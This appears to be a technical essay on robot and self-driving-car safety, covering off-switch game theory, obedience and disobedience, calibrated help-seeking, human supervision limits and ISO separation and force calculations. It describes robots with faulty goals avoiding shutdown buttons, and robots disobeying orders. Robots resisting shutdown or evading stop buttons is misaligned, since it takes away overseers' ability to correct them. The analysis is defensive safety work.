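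variance of the estimate × responsiveness of the person − size of the expected value × chance that the person overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is, on average, to allow an action for each extra point of value. It is zero for someone who presses the switch at random, so the robot has no reason to consult her.

A designer could make the robot ask more often by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants. This makes the robot less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In the game, the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might gain by disabling its off switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

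Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends the robot a signal about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a possible alternative to relying on uncertainty, Thornley's proposal for an agent that is neutral between running for a longer or a shorter time. Such an agent would not need to doubt its goal to accept a shutdown.

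### The price of obedience

The simplest safeguard against an overconfident robot is to make it obey every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a robot can do no better than the orders it gets. If the person sometimes gives a bad order, a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders so far can do better on average, but only by disobeying some of them. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

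That argument assumes that the robot has the right model of her preferences. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which ten features of an action mattered to the person, and left some of them out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features did less harm. The robot obeyed more than necessary but still outperformed one that always obeyed. If the factory arm has no measure of its distance from people, it may treat "wait there" as a mistake, because none of the goals it considers would make waiting the best action.

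The effect of a wrong value for the person's rationality, β, also depends on how the robot infers the person's goal. If the robot ignores any prior and acts on whichever goal makes the person's orders most probable, a wrong β does not change what it does, because the error scales all the estimated rewards by the same factor. A wrong β can change the actions of a robot that uses a prior, which is why the arm that started with a strong prior for speed was so sensitive to it.

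Milli and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, the robot's model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

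They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. The case for obedience is strongest for orders to stop. Suppose a needless stop counts as a loss of half a point, for the factory's lost time, and ignoring a justified one counts as a loss of 20. Ignoring the worker's order would then make sense only if the probability that she was mistaken were above 97%, and an arm with a faulty model can't reliably estimate that probability. The arm can, however, safely refuse an order to go ahead if following it would break a fixed limit.

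### A stop command that does not depend on the robot's beliefs

A robot with a faulty goal may have no reason to obey a stop command. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest. In one robot in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot scores the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whoever it is working for. A shutdown button doesn't change this, because the robot scores continuing above stopping, no matter what it learns about the person. One time in twenty, somebody loses 50 points. The average loss is therefore 2.5, which is more than the working robots can gain.

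The off-switch theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. This robot is uncertain about the person, but it doesn't consider that its own arithmetic could be wrong.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down on command. The person can order the safe action and, if the robot takes the risky one anyway, shut it down before the harm occurs. The outcome has a value of 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But the fix fails if the robot can reach its goal by a path where nobody can press the shutdown button, because a faulty robot will take it.

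Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown is not a reliable remedy. If the reward is large, even a working robot will shut itself down to collect it. If the reward equals what the robot would have received by carrying on, even a slight gain or loss from avoiding the button will determine whether it avoids the button or accepts shutdown.

The test for missing features has a similar gap. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats two different actions as one. The robot watches a person repeatedly choose the better action and passes the test because it predicts her choices perfectly, but it then performs the worse action every time.

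Carey therefore wants the stop command to run through a module that is small enough for engineers to verify and that works even if the rest of the software is wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove or avoid that module. Without it, stopping the robot would depend on getting every prior, reward function and list of actions right, which is too much to rely on when the stop button exists for cases where something is wrong.

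On the factory arm, the stop button should cut power to the motors through a circuit that the planning software can't alter. The engineers must also check how the arm responds to being stopped. If its training counts every stop as a failed delivery, it could learn to approach benches from the side where workers can't reach the button. The engineers can leave stops out of the training score, and check for this behavior by comparing the arm's routes before and after a period with many stops.

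The taxi's stop button should trigger the fallback, because a button that simply braked the car would be dangerous in a freeway lane.

### Growing cautious when people defy prediction

A stop button works only if someone presses it, but a robot can also become more careful by itself when people stop behaving as its model predicts. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats the model parameter β as a measure of how well the model fits the person at that moment, whatever the reason for a poor fit. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with every movement it observes. When β is likely to be low, the robot's predictions of where the person will go cover more of the room, so it has to leave the person more space.

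For example, suppose a robot considers only β = 2 and β = 0.1, starts with equal probabilities, and watches someone whose direct path scores two points more than a detour. A single detour cuts the probability of β = 2 from 0.50 to 0.04, while five direct steps from the same starting point raise it only to 0.95. Confidence therefore falls faster than it builds, which is appropriate for a machine that can hurt people.

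Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a small simulated four-rotor drone crossed the same space. The drone rejected any point on its path where it estimated the chance of a collision to be above 1%. They compared this drone with one version that always trusted its predictions and another that never did.

| Situation | Result of adjusting confidence |
|---|---|
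| The person walks straight to a known destination | About as safe and fast as the fixed versions |
| The person avoids a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about | Usually kept farther away than either fixed version, and arrived sooner |
| The person heads for a destination missing from the robot's list | Similar distances, but several seconds faster |

The coffee spill is the most encouraging case, because the robot became safer without identifying what it had missed. But the recorded people couldn't react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people won't react. The 1% limit also applied to each moment separately, so the chance of a collision somewhere along the whole path could be higher, although the robot kept replanning.

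In a successor paper, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) used the method on a wheeled robot in a room with real people. A graphics processor predicted one person's movements about 125 times a second, or five people's movements 11 times a second. The robot travelled at up to 1.1 metres a second, and the room was 9.6 by 5.4 metres.

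With several people present, the uncertain predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having the model assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. This makes the robot more useful, but a worker standing at a bench may jump back when something falls. They also saw near misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and differences between the model and real behaviour. People also changed course in response to the robot. Even with faster prediction, the robot evidently still needs a safeguard that works when the prediction is wrong.

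Other recent methods calibrate the predictions against past errors. *CoCoNav* (2026) adjusts its safety margins as a robot moves through a crowd, because a fixed margin may not suit errors that change over time. Its guarantee covers only the long-run share of errors that exceed the margin, so several could still occur in quick succession. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the regions where a person may move and passes them to a separate safety shield.

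### Asking for help at a calibrated rate

A robot that is unsure of an instruction can ask what the person meant. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that decides when to ask. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean.

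KnowNo uses a language model to propose up to four next steps, then adds "an option not listed here". The model scores each option. These scores are often overconfident, so the engineers calibrate them with conformal prediction. They collect 400 example situations, label the right option in each, and look up the score the model gave it. For a success rate of 85%, they choose a threshold that at least 341 of the 400 right options reached. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks for help.

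With a threshold of 0.2, the robot would ask if the plastic bowl scored 0.6 and the metal one 0.3. It would go ahead if the scores were 0.85 and 0.1. The guarantee holds even with a worse language model, because the robot asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, the robot still chose correct plans often enough, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that added up the model's uncalibrated scores, set to reach the same rate of correct plans.

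| Test on real robots | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help with KnowNo | Help with the simpler method | Completed tasks with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food in several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps | 72% of steps | 38% |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks | 81% of tasks | 51% |

In the kitchen, the robot chose correctly 87% of the time but finished only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee assumes it can carry out whatever it chooses. The guarantee also assumes that new situations resemble the 400 examples, the robot describes the scene correctly, and people answer its questions correctly. If the robot asks 67% of the time and people answer wrongly one time in ten, the guaranteed rate of correct plans could fall from 85% to about 78%.

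The guarantee is also an average, so a robot serving ten equally busy benches could meet an 85% target with 94% success at nine of them and 4% at the tenth. An 85% success rate is useful for tidying a kitchen but far too low for preventing injuries. A conformal threshold can't guarantee 99.99% success without at least 9,999 examples. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every option and always ask.

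Later papers have tackled some of these problems. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model for use with this kind of calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when each decision affects the next, new situations are less likely to resemble the examples. Ren and colleagues had partly dealt with this by calibrating whole sequences of decisions, but new sequences must still resemble those in the examples.

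The most useful addition is a way for the robot to recognise that it can't do the job. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, describes the outcomes in words and judges which fit the instruction. If one clearly fits, the robot acts. If several might, it asks what the person meant. If none does, it asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

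This robot reached its 85% target when putting a cup in one of two bins, but fell slightly short when inserting a block into a hole and in a simulated assembly task. With 40 trials, a measured 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 94%. In the cup task, people had to guide the robot for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions were always right, so a robot that wrongly predicts a clear path to the bin would still act with confidence.

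### Whether the person can deliver

All of these methods eventually rely on a person, and e includes correct answers that arrive too late as well as bad judgement. If a supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, an arm moving at 0.8 metres a second travels 1.2 metres before it begins to slow down.

Drivers can take far longer. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency, and they took from about 2 seconds to about 26. They were slower, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers nearly half a mile in 26 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, but they may have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. A designer who plans for the average driver will leave too little time for slower ones.

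A supervisor who gets no alert has a harder job. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more jumps. Supervising a reliable robot is even less eventful. If an arm needs one intervention every 400 hours, a full-time supervisor has to step in about once every ten weeks.

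Improving the robot may therefore make its supervisor worse. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) tested a version of this idea, that people correct a highly competent robot later because they trust it more. If that is right, the robot's failure rate cannot simply be multiplied by the supervisor's. If a robot fails once in a thousand tasks and a person misses one failure in ten, multiplying gives one accident in ten thousand tasks, but that estimate is too low if the person stops watching because the robot so rarely fails.

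On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, and had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

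The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber had removed other protections while relying on a person to stay alert while monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly. An attentive operator might well have prevented the crash, but Uber had no good reason to expect its operators to always be attentive.

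Remote assistance avoids some of these problems because the car requests help instead of relying on someone to notice, but it introduces others. An assistant sees the street through cameras, over a connection that can fail, and may be responsible for many cars. Suppose one person serves 20 taxis. If each taxi calls once every two hours on average and each call takes two minutes, that person is busy only a third of the time. But if a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 taxis call at once, the last one waits 38 minutes.

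Something similar happened in San Francisco during a large power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. So many cars asked that answers were delayed, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A company that bases its staffing on ordinary days will have too few staff when its cars need the most help.

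### What a supervisor may be credited with

A permission should rely on a supervisor only for what tests have shown that person can do in time. The tests should include faults that engineers introduce without warning, some of them late in a shift. If supervisors catch all 30 planted faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as about one in ten, so e should be set to about 0.1.

| What the person does | What the permission may assume | Condition |
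|---|---|---|
| Answers a question while the robot waits safely | The accuracy measured for that kind of question | Waiting longer never creates a hazard |
| Takes over a moving machine after an alert | A successful takeover, at the rate measured in trials | The machine stays safe for longer than the slowest credible response |
| Watches for faults with no alert | The catch rate for planted faults, and only for hazards that develop slowly | Short shifts and checks on attention |
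| Helps a taxi remotely | Getting the car moving again | The car is already in a safe place and can stay there if nobody answers |

Human supervision should get no credit for hazards that develop faster than a person can react, however conscientious the supervisor. The arm should therefore pull back from the bench before it asks a question, so that a slow answer only delays the work. The freeway taxi should get no credit for its remote staff until it has left the active lanes.

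## Physical limits that hold when the robot misreads people

Some hazards develop too fast for a supervisor to help, and an arm that misreads a worker with high confidence won't request help. Factory engineers faced a similar problem long before robots tried to infer what people want, because ordinary robot arms have no model of the people near them. The engineers' protections depend on things a sensor can measure, such as where a person is, how fast the machine is moving and how hard it is pressing, so the protections work the same way whether the arm's β is right, wrong or meaningless.

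### Fences, distance and force

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes a revision that took nearly eight years and incorporated ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that share space with people. Part 1 is for companies that build robots, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that fit a robot with a gripper, program it and install it.

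The oldest protection is a fence with an interlocked gate, which stops the robot arm when someone opens the gate. If a person could walk from the gate to the arm before it stopped, the integrator has to move the fence back or fit a lock that holds the gate shut until the arm is still. Closing the gate must not restart the arm, because somebody may still be inside. A fence works whatever the arm is trying to do, as long as the arm can't reach or throw anything over it. But an arm that hands parts to people can't do its job behind a fence.

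Speed and separation monitoring protects people by keeping them at a distance from the moving robot, without a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement where a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The robot slows steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field.

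Such a scanner usually treats a passing delivery cart as a person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) proposes using thermal cameras to tell the two apart, so that the robot can keep working when a cart comes close. This would save time but bring back some of the risk that the scanner avoids, because a system that mistook a person for a cart would let the robot come too close to them. Clothing, helmets and masks all weaken the heat signal that the cameras rely on.

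Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or squeeze. The factory arm needs this method at the benches because it must come close to people to hand them parts.

### Why the standard approves an application

Only an application can be validated as collaborative (ISO, 2025, Part 2). The 2025 standard does not use the term "collaborative robot", though a manufacturer may sell an arm under that name. The application includes the robot, its gripper, the parts it carries, its program and the equipment around it. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues.

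How dangerous a robot arm's push is also depends on the shape of what the arm holds, so a certificate for the bare arm could not cover both a flat object and a sharp one. A push of 60 newtons produces a pressure of 6 newtons per square centimetre through a flat surface of 10 square centimetres, but 600 newtons per square centimetre through a metal corner of 0.1 square centimetres.

The factory therefore needs a new assessment whenever the part, gripper or bench layout changes, even if the software hasn't. Part 2 covers an arm mounted on a mobile platform but excludes hazards from the platform's driving, so the integrator has to assess the wheeled base separately under another standard.

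### How far away is far enough

Himmelsbach and colleagues set out the separation formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far someone can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects them. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

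Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second. The robot moves at 1.0 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. If it brakes steadily, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, so it travels 0.15 metres while braking. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses the same simplification. At half the starting speed, the robot brakes for 0.15 seconds and travels about 0.04 metres in that time.

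| Term | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (S_h) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.40 m |
| Robot's movement before braking (S_r) | 0.10 m | 0.05 m |
| Robot's movement while braking (S_s) | 0.15 m | 0.04 m |
| Allowances (C + Z_d + Z_r) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | 1.09 m | 0.69 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person's movement. Halving the robot's speed shortens the distance by 0.40 metres, and 0.24 metres of that is because the person has less time to walk.

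Slower sensing also increases the distance the robot must keep from people. At full speed, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, used learned vision to locate individual body parts and cut the time for a robot task by up to 15%. They note that the distance calculation must use the system's longest delay, which occurs when a person appears just after the camera has taken a picture. They describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

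The formula and the walking speed are both current. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the separation formulas are now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. The approach speeds come from ISO 13855, which ISO (2024) has since revised. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new edition's speeds as 1.6 metres a second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching arm. If the higher speed gives a distance above half a metre, the designer may recalculate with 1.6, as long as the result is at least half a metre. Both columns of the table meet this condition.

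The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also has a term for a hazard that moves after the sensor detects someone. For the faster robot, this term is 0.25 metres, the same as S_r and S_s together, or slightly more if the robot could be speeding up when the sensor triggers. ISO 10218-2 still cites the 2010 edition by date, so an integrator who uses the newer method should record which edition each calculation follows.

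The factory's draft permission limits the arm to 0.25 metres a second within a metre of anyone. Suppose the arm is travelling at 0.8 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 metres a second every second. Before it reaches the permitted speed, the gap between it and an approaching worker shrinks by about 0.8 metres. Adding the one-metre limit and 0.2 metres of allowances gives two metres, so the arm must start slowing when the worker is that far away. Its scanner therefore needs a clear view for two metres in every direction someone could come from, including round the ends of storage racks.

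### How hard the robot may push

Force limits depend on whether the robot hits a part of the body that is free to move away (transient contact) or traps it against something (quasi-static contact). Hartmann and colleagues report that the revised standard gives force and pressure limits for both kinds of contact in 29 regions of the body. These limits are based on pain thresholds and appear in an annex that is only guidance, but the standard does require integrators to measure the forces and pressures in the finished application.

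*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) outlines how a force limit becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring that absorbs the energy of the collision:

maximum speed = force limit ÷ √(stiffness × combined mass)

The combined mass is the product of the robot's and the body part's effective masses divided by their sum. If the body part is trapped, the combined mass is the robot's effective mass.

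The draft permission allows the arm to push with up to 60 newtons. If its moving parts behave like a mass of 10 kilograms, illustrative figures for the body give these speeds:

| Contact | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Speed at which the force reaches 60 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 25 newtons per millimetre | 40 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 75 newtons per millimetre | 0.6 kg | 0.29 m/s |
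| Hand, trapped against the bench | 75 newtons per millimetre | Cannot move away | 0.07 m/s |

At the draft's speed limit of 0.25 metres a second, the arm therefore stays within the draft's force limit only when it hits a free hand. It would hit a chest with about 112 newtons and a trapped hand with about 217. The factory could slow the arm further near the bench, or add padding. Padding that makes the contact four times softer doubles the permitted speed. The factory also has to make sure the arm stops pushing and lets go, because the motors can keep pressing on a trapped hand after the first impact.

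These limits are about injury and pain, so a worker might still find a permitted push unpleasant, particularly if it happens every few minutes.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

A small, verifiable module like the one Carey wanted for stop commands can also override a learned planner without anyone pressing a button. Engineers place it between the planner and the motors and prove that it works.

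*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes such a system, built for a small four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software plans the route and sends speed commands. A separate monitor reads the laser scanner, and its only rule is to order a stop if an obstacle is within 5 centimetres. A third program passes the navigation software's commands to the motors, or sends a speed of zero if the monitor has ordered a stop.

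Benjumea and colleagues checked the monitor with a tool that explores every possible run of a program. They used another tool to prove that, in a model of the third program, a stop order always overrides the navigation software. In simulation, the monitor had to intervene several times, even after they adjusted the navigation software to keep away from obstacles. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time one came too close.

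The proof shows only that if the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it will eventually register the robot as stopped. The checking tool couldn't handle deadlines, so the proof sets no time limit for this. It also doesn't show that 5 centimetres is enough. A robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is moving slower than about 0.3 metres per second. A person walking towards it covers 5 centimetres in about 0.03 seconds.

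The prototype's monitor also shares its scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both the monitor and the navigation. Benjumea and colleagues say that the monitor should have its own hardware in a final version. A factory version should also require someone to reset the robot after a stop, because the prototype starts moving again once the way is clear.

A safety filter is less blunt than a stop, because it changes the planner's command only as much as it needs to. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built one for an industrial arm. Five hundred times a second, the filter predicts how close the person would get if the robot braked now, and subtracts a minimum distance of 0.25 metres to get a safety margin. It then looks for the command closest to the planned one that satisfies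 this rule:

rate of change of the margin ≥ −γ × margin

The constant γ sets how late the filter can intervene. If γ is 10 per second, the filter lets a 10-centimetre margin shrink by up to 1 metre per second and a 1-centimetre margin by up to 0.1 metres per second. It does not let a margin of zero shrink at all.

Parma and colleagues compared two filters with a standard separation monitor in 15,000-second simulations of a pick-and-place task. The robot completed 41 laps of the task with the standard monitor. With a filter that let it dodge freely, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its waypoints and sometimes swung into the operator's space. With a filter that kept it close to the planned path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of its waypoints. Factories have a reason to prefer this second filter to the standard monitor because the robot completes far more laps, and workers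 have a reason to disable a monitor that constantly stops the robot.

In Parma and colleagues' test with a real person, the robot was at times closer than the minimum distance and still approaching, although they describe the filter's safety as mathematically guaranteed. This happened when the person moved quickly and the robot couldn't reverse in time. The filter assumes that a person's acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, but people's acceleration varies. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would make the robot safer but slower.

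### What a guarantee rests on

Any guarantee from these methods depends first on the sensor detecting the person. A horizontal scanner near the floor may detect a worker's legs but miss an arm reaching over the bench, and a stack of boxes can hide someone completely. The formula's allowances cover measurement errors and reaching, but not a person the sensor never detects.

The guarantee also depends on how fast people move. Someone running at 3 metres a second towards the robot in the worked example would reach it about 0.3 seconds after crossing the 1.09-metre line, while the robot is still moving at nearly 0.4 metres a second. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes people move at only 0.8 metres a second because the workspace is small. At the usual 1.6 metres a second, its robot would need another 18 centimetres of separation.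 An assessor should therefore look for the calculation's assumed speed first.

The robot's brakes must perform as they did in the tests, even with the heaviest load it will carry. Pilz advises designers who measure a machine's response time to use the slowest of ten measurements, but even that is weak evidence of how quickly the machine will stop with worn brakes or a heavier part. The electronics must also be reliable enough, and ISO 13849 defines performance levels for this.

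The learned planner must not be able to change the limits. Hartmann and colleagues report that the revised ISO 10218 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, and checksums that show whether a setting has changed. The factory should apply the same rule to its own software, so that no update to the arm's estimates can alter a speed limit or shrink a protective field.

Finally, nearly all of these methods rely on the robot being safe once it stops, which is usually true of an arm bolted to the floor but not of every machine.

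### A humanoid that falls when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall over, a problem that *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the fail-passive gap. A conventional emergency stop disconnects the motors, and the machine then stays safe without power or software. A humanoid has to keep balancing to stay safe, so it depends on the same software that may have failed.

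A fall also involves far more energy than a push. If an 80-kilogram humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres, the fall releases about 700 joules, while ten kilograms of robot arm moving at 0.25 metres a second carry about 0.3 joules. Limits on the humanoid's hand speed and grip would not reduce the energy of a fall.

Ding and colleagues at Siemens put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a workspace measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor enclosed most of it, and a light curtain, which detects anything that breaks its beams, guarded the open side. When someone crossed the curtain, a safety controller sent the robot a command to stop and stand still. The team could use established methods to assess everything up to that command, but not the robot's response, because nobody had determined how often the balancing software fails.

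The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop moving, and Ding and colleagues put the whole system's worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the workspace. Making the robot stop faster is difficult because a sudden stop can topple it, and if it has one foot in the air, it has to put that foot down first.

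They also cut the communication link in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but even a robot that fell in one trial out of five would get through 12 trials without falling about 7% of the time.

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which its members can still change. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028. A second part, on how to install these robots in a workplace, will follow.

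For now, factories mostly keep people away from humanoids. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in 2026 describes Agility's robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid will try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapse onto itself instead of toppling outwards. Dexmate avoids the problem of falling by mounting its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base. The makers say they know of no serious injuries, though few humanoids have worked close to people.

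For now, humanoid robots should work inside a cage that is either strong enough to hold a falling robot or whose walls stand farther away than the robot can fall. A humanoid can work there without a supervisor, but that doesn't justify letting the same robot work beside people. A wheeled base is the better choice for any job that doesn't need legs.

### A car that cannot simply stop

The separation formula works because the robot can make the situation safe on its own by stopping. A person who then walks into it will probably be no worse off than if they had walked into a table. When a taxi stops on a freeway, the danger comes from the vehicles behind it. A driver following at 65 miles an hour who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 115 metres to stop. The taxi can control its distance from the car in front, but it can't ensure that the driver behind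 leaves enough room.

Benjumea and colleagues warn that even their slow inspection robot may not be safe after it stops, because it might come to rest beside a hazard. The taxi's monitor, like its stop button, must therefore trigger the fallback instead of just braking. To carry out the fallback, the taxi needs a second control system, with its own power, steering, brakes and sensors, that can drive it to the shoulder when the main system fails.

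This backup is much harder to verify than a rule about 5 centimetres, because it has to find the lane markings, judge gaps in traffic and keep working for up to the 30 seconds the draft permission allows. Engineers can make it simpler than the main driver, since it never needs to overtake, turn left or choose a destination. But it still has to interpret a scene, so its guarantee is weaker than that of a switch that cuts power to a motor.

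The monitor can also act before a failure becomes an emergency. If the backup steering fails while the main steering still works, the taxi should leave at the next exit, because one more fault could strand it in a lane. Ding and colleagues discuss a similar learned monitor for humanoids that predicts whether the robot can still stop without falling and intervenes before it is too late. They note that it gives a probability and not a certifiable guarantee. The same would be true of a learned monitor in a car.

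### Which wrong goals get through

Tested limits on distance, speed and force can justify removing the supervisor who was there to prevent collisions with the factory arm, even if the arm is poor at estimating what workers want. This makes the limits the strongest argument for letting the arm work unsupervised. But they protect people only from hazards that engineers have found a way to measure.

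| What the robot has wrongly learned | Do the limits prevent harm? |
|---|---|
| Workers like the arm to be close | Mostly; it may crowd them, but it can't hit them hard |
| Faster delivery is always better | Yes, if a separate circuit enforces the speed limit |
| Workers always want more parts | No; it can fill a bench slowly and gently |
| Any part that fits is the right part | No; the harm may appear later, in the finished product |
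| Carts should pass close to the press | Only if someone has made the area around the press off limits |
| A doorway is a good place to wait | Only if someone has marked it as an area to keep clear |
| Stopping is always safe on a road | Only if a rule forbids avoidable stops in a lane and the backup can enforce it |

Stopping the arm makes things worse when it is blocking a doorway. If it stops in front of a fire exit and people crowd around it, the separation monitor will keep it there. The arm needs a release that lets people push it aside by hand with the power off.

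Some of these gaps are easy to close once somebody notices them. For example, the factory can program a boundary around the press into the monitor. But no boundary can define which part a worker needs next. If a wrong part could make the finished product dangerous, a separate check, such as a barcode reader at the bench, has to catch it before anyone fits it.

The limits do less to justify autonomy for the taxi. They can cap its speed, enforce a gap to the car in front and keep it off roads without a shoulder, but switching it off doesn't make it safe. The case for letting it drive alone on a freeway therefore has to rest mostly on evidence of how well it drives and how reliably it reaches the shoulder after a fault.

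## Working out how much evidence is enough

A robot that has never hurt anyone may be very safe, or it may have been in use for only a short time. To tell which, an assessor first has to work out what accident rates the robot's clean record rules out.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a taxi has the same small probability p of a harmful event in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. Its chance of driving n miles without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises, so statisticians usually reject every value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot reject satisfies:

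(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is almost exactly e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so:

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 clean miles, the company has therefore ruled out only rates above one event per 16,700 miles. According to the benchmark Waymo uses, human drivers on the streets where its taxis run average one injury crash about every 256,000 miles. A car 15 times as dangerous as those drivers could still complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Minimum test mileages, such as those California sets by law, mean little without this calculation.

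The same formula applies to operating hours. A protective stop that only just meets level d averages one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this through operation alone takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 125 days for 1,000 robots running continuously. A single arm would need about 340 years, so engineers calculate a stop's reliability from failure data on its components.

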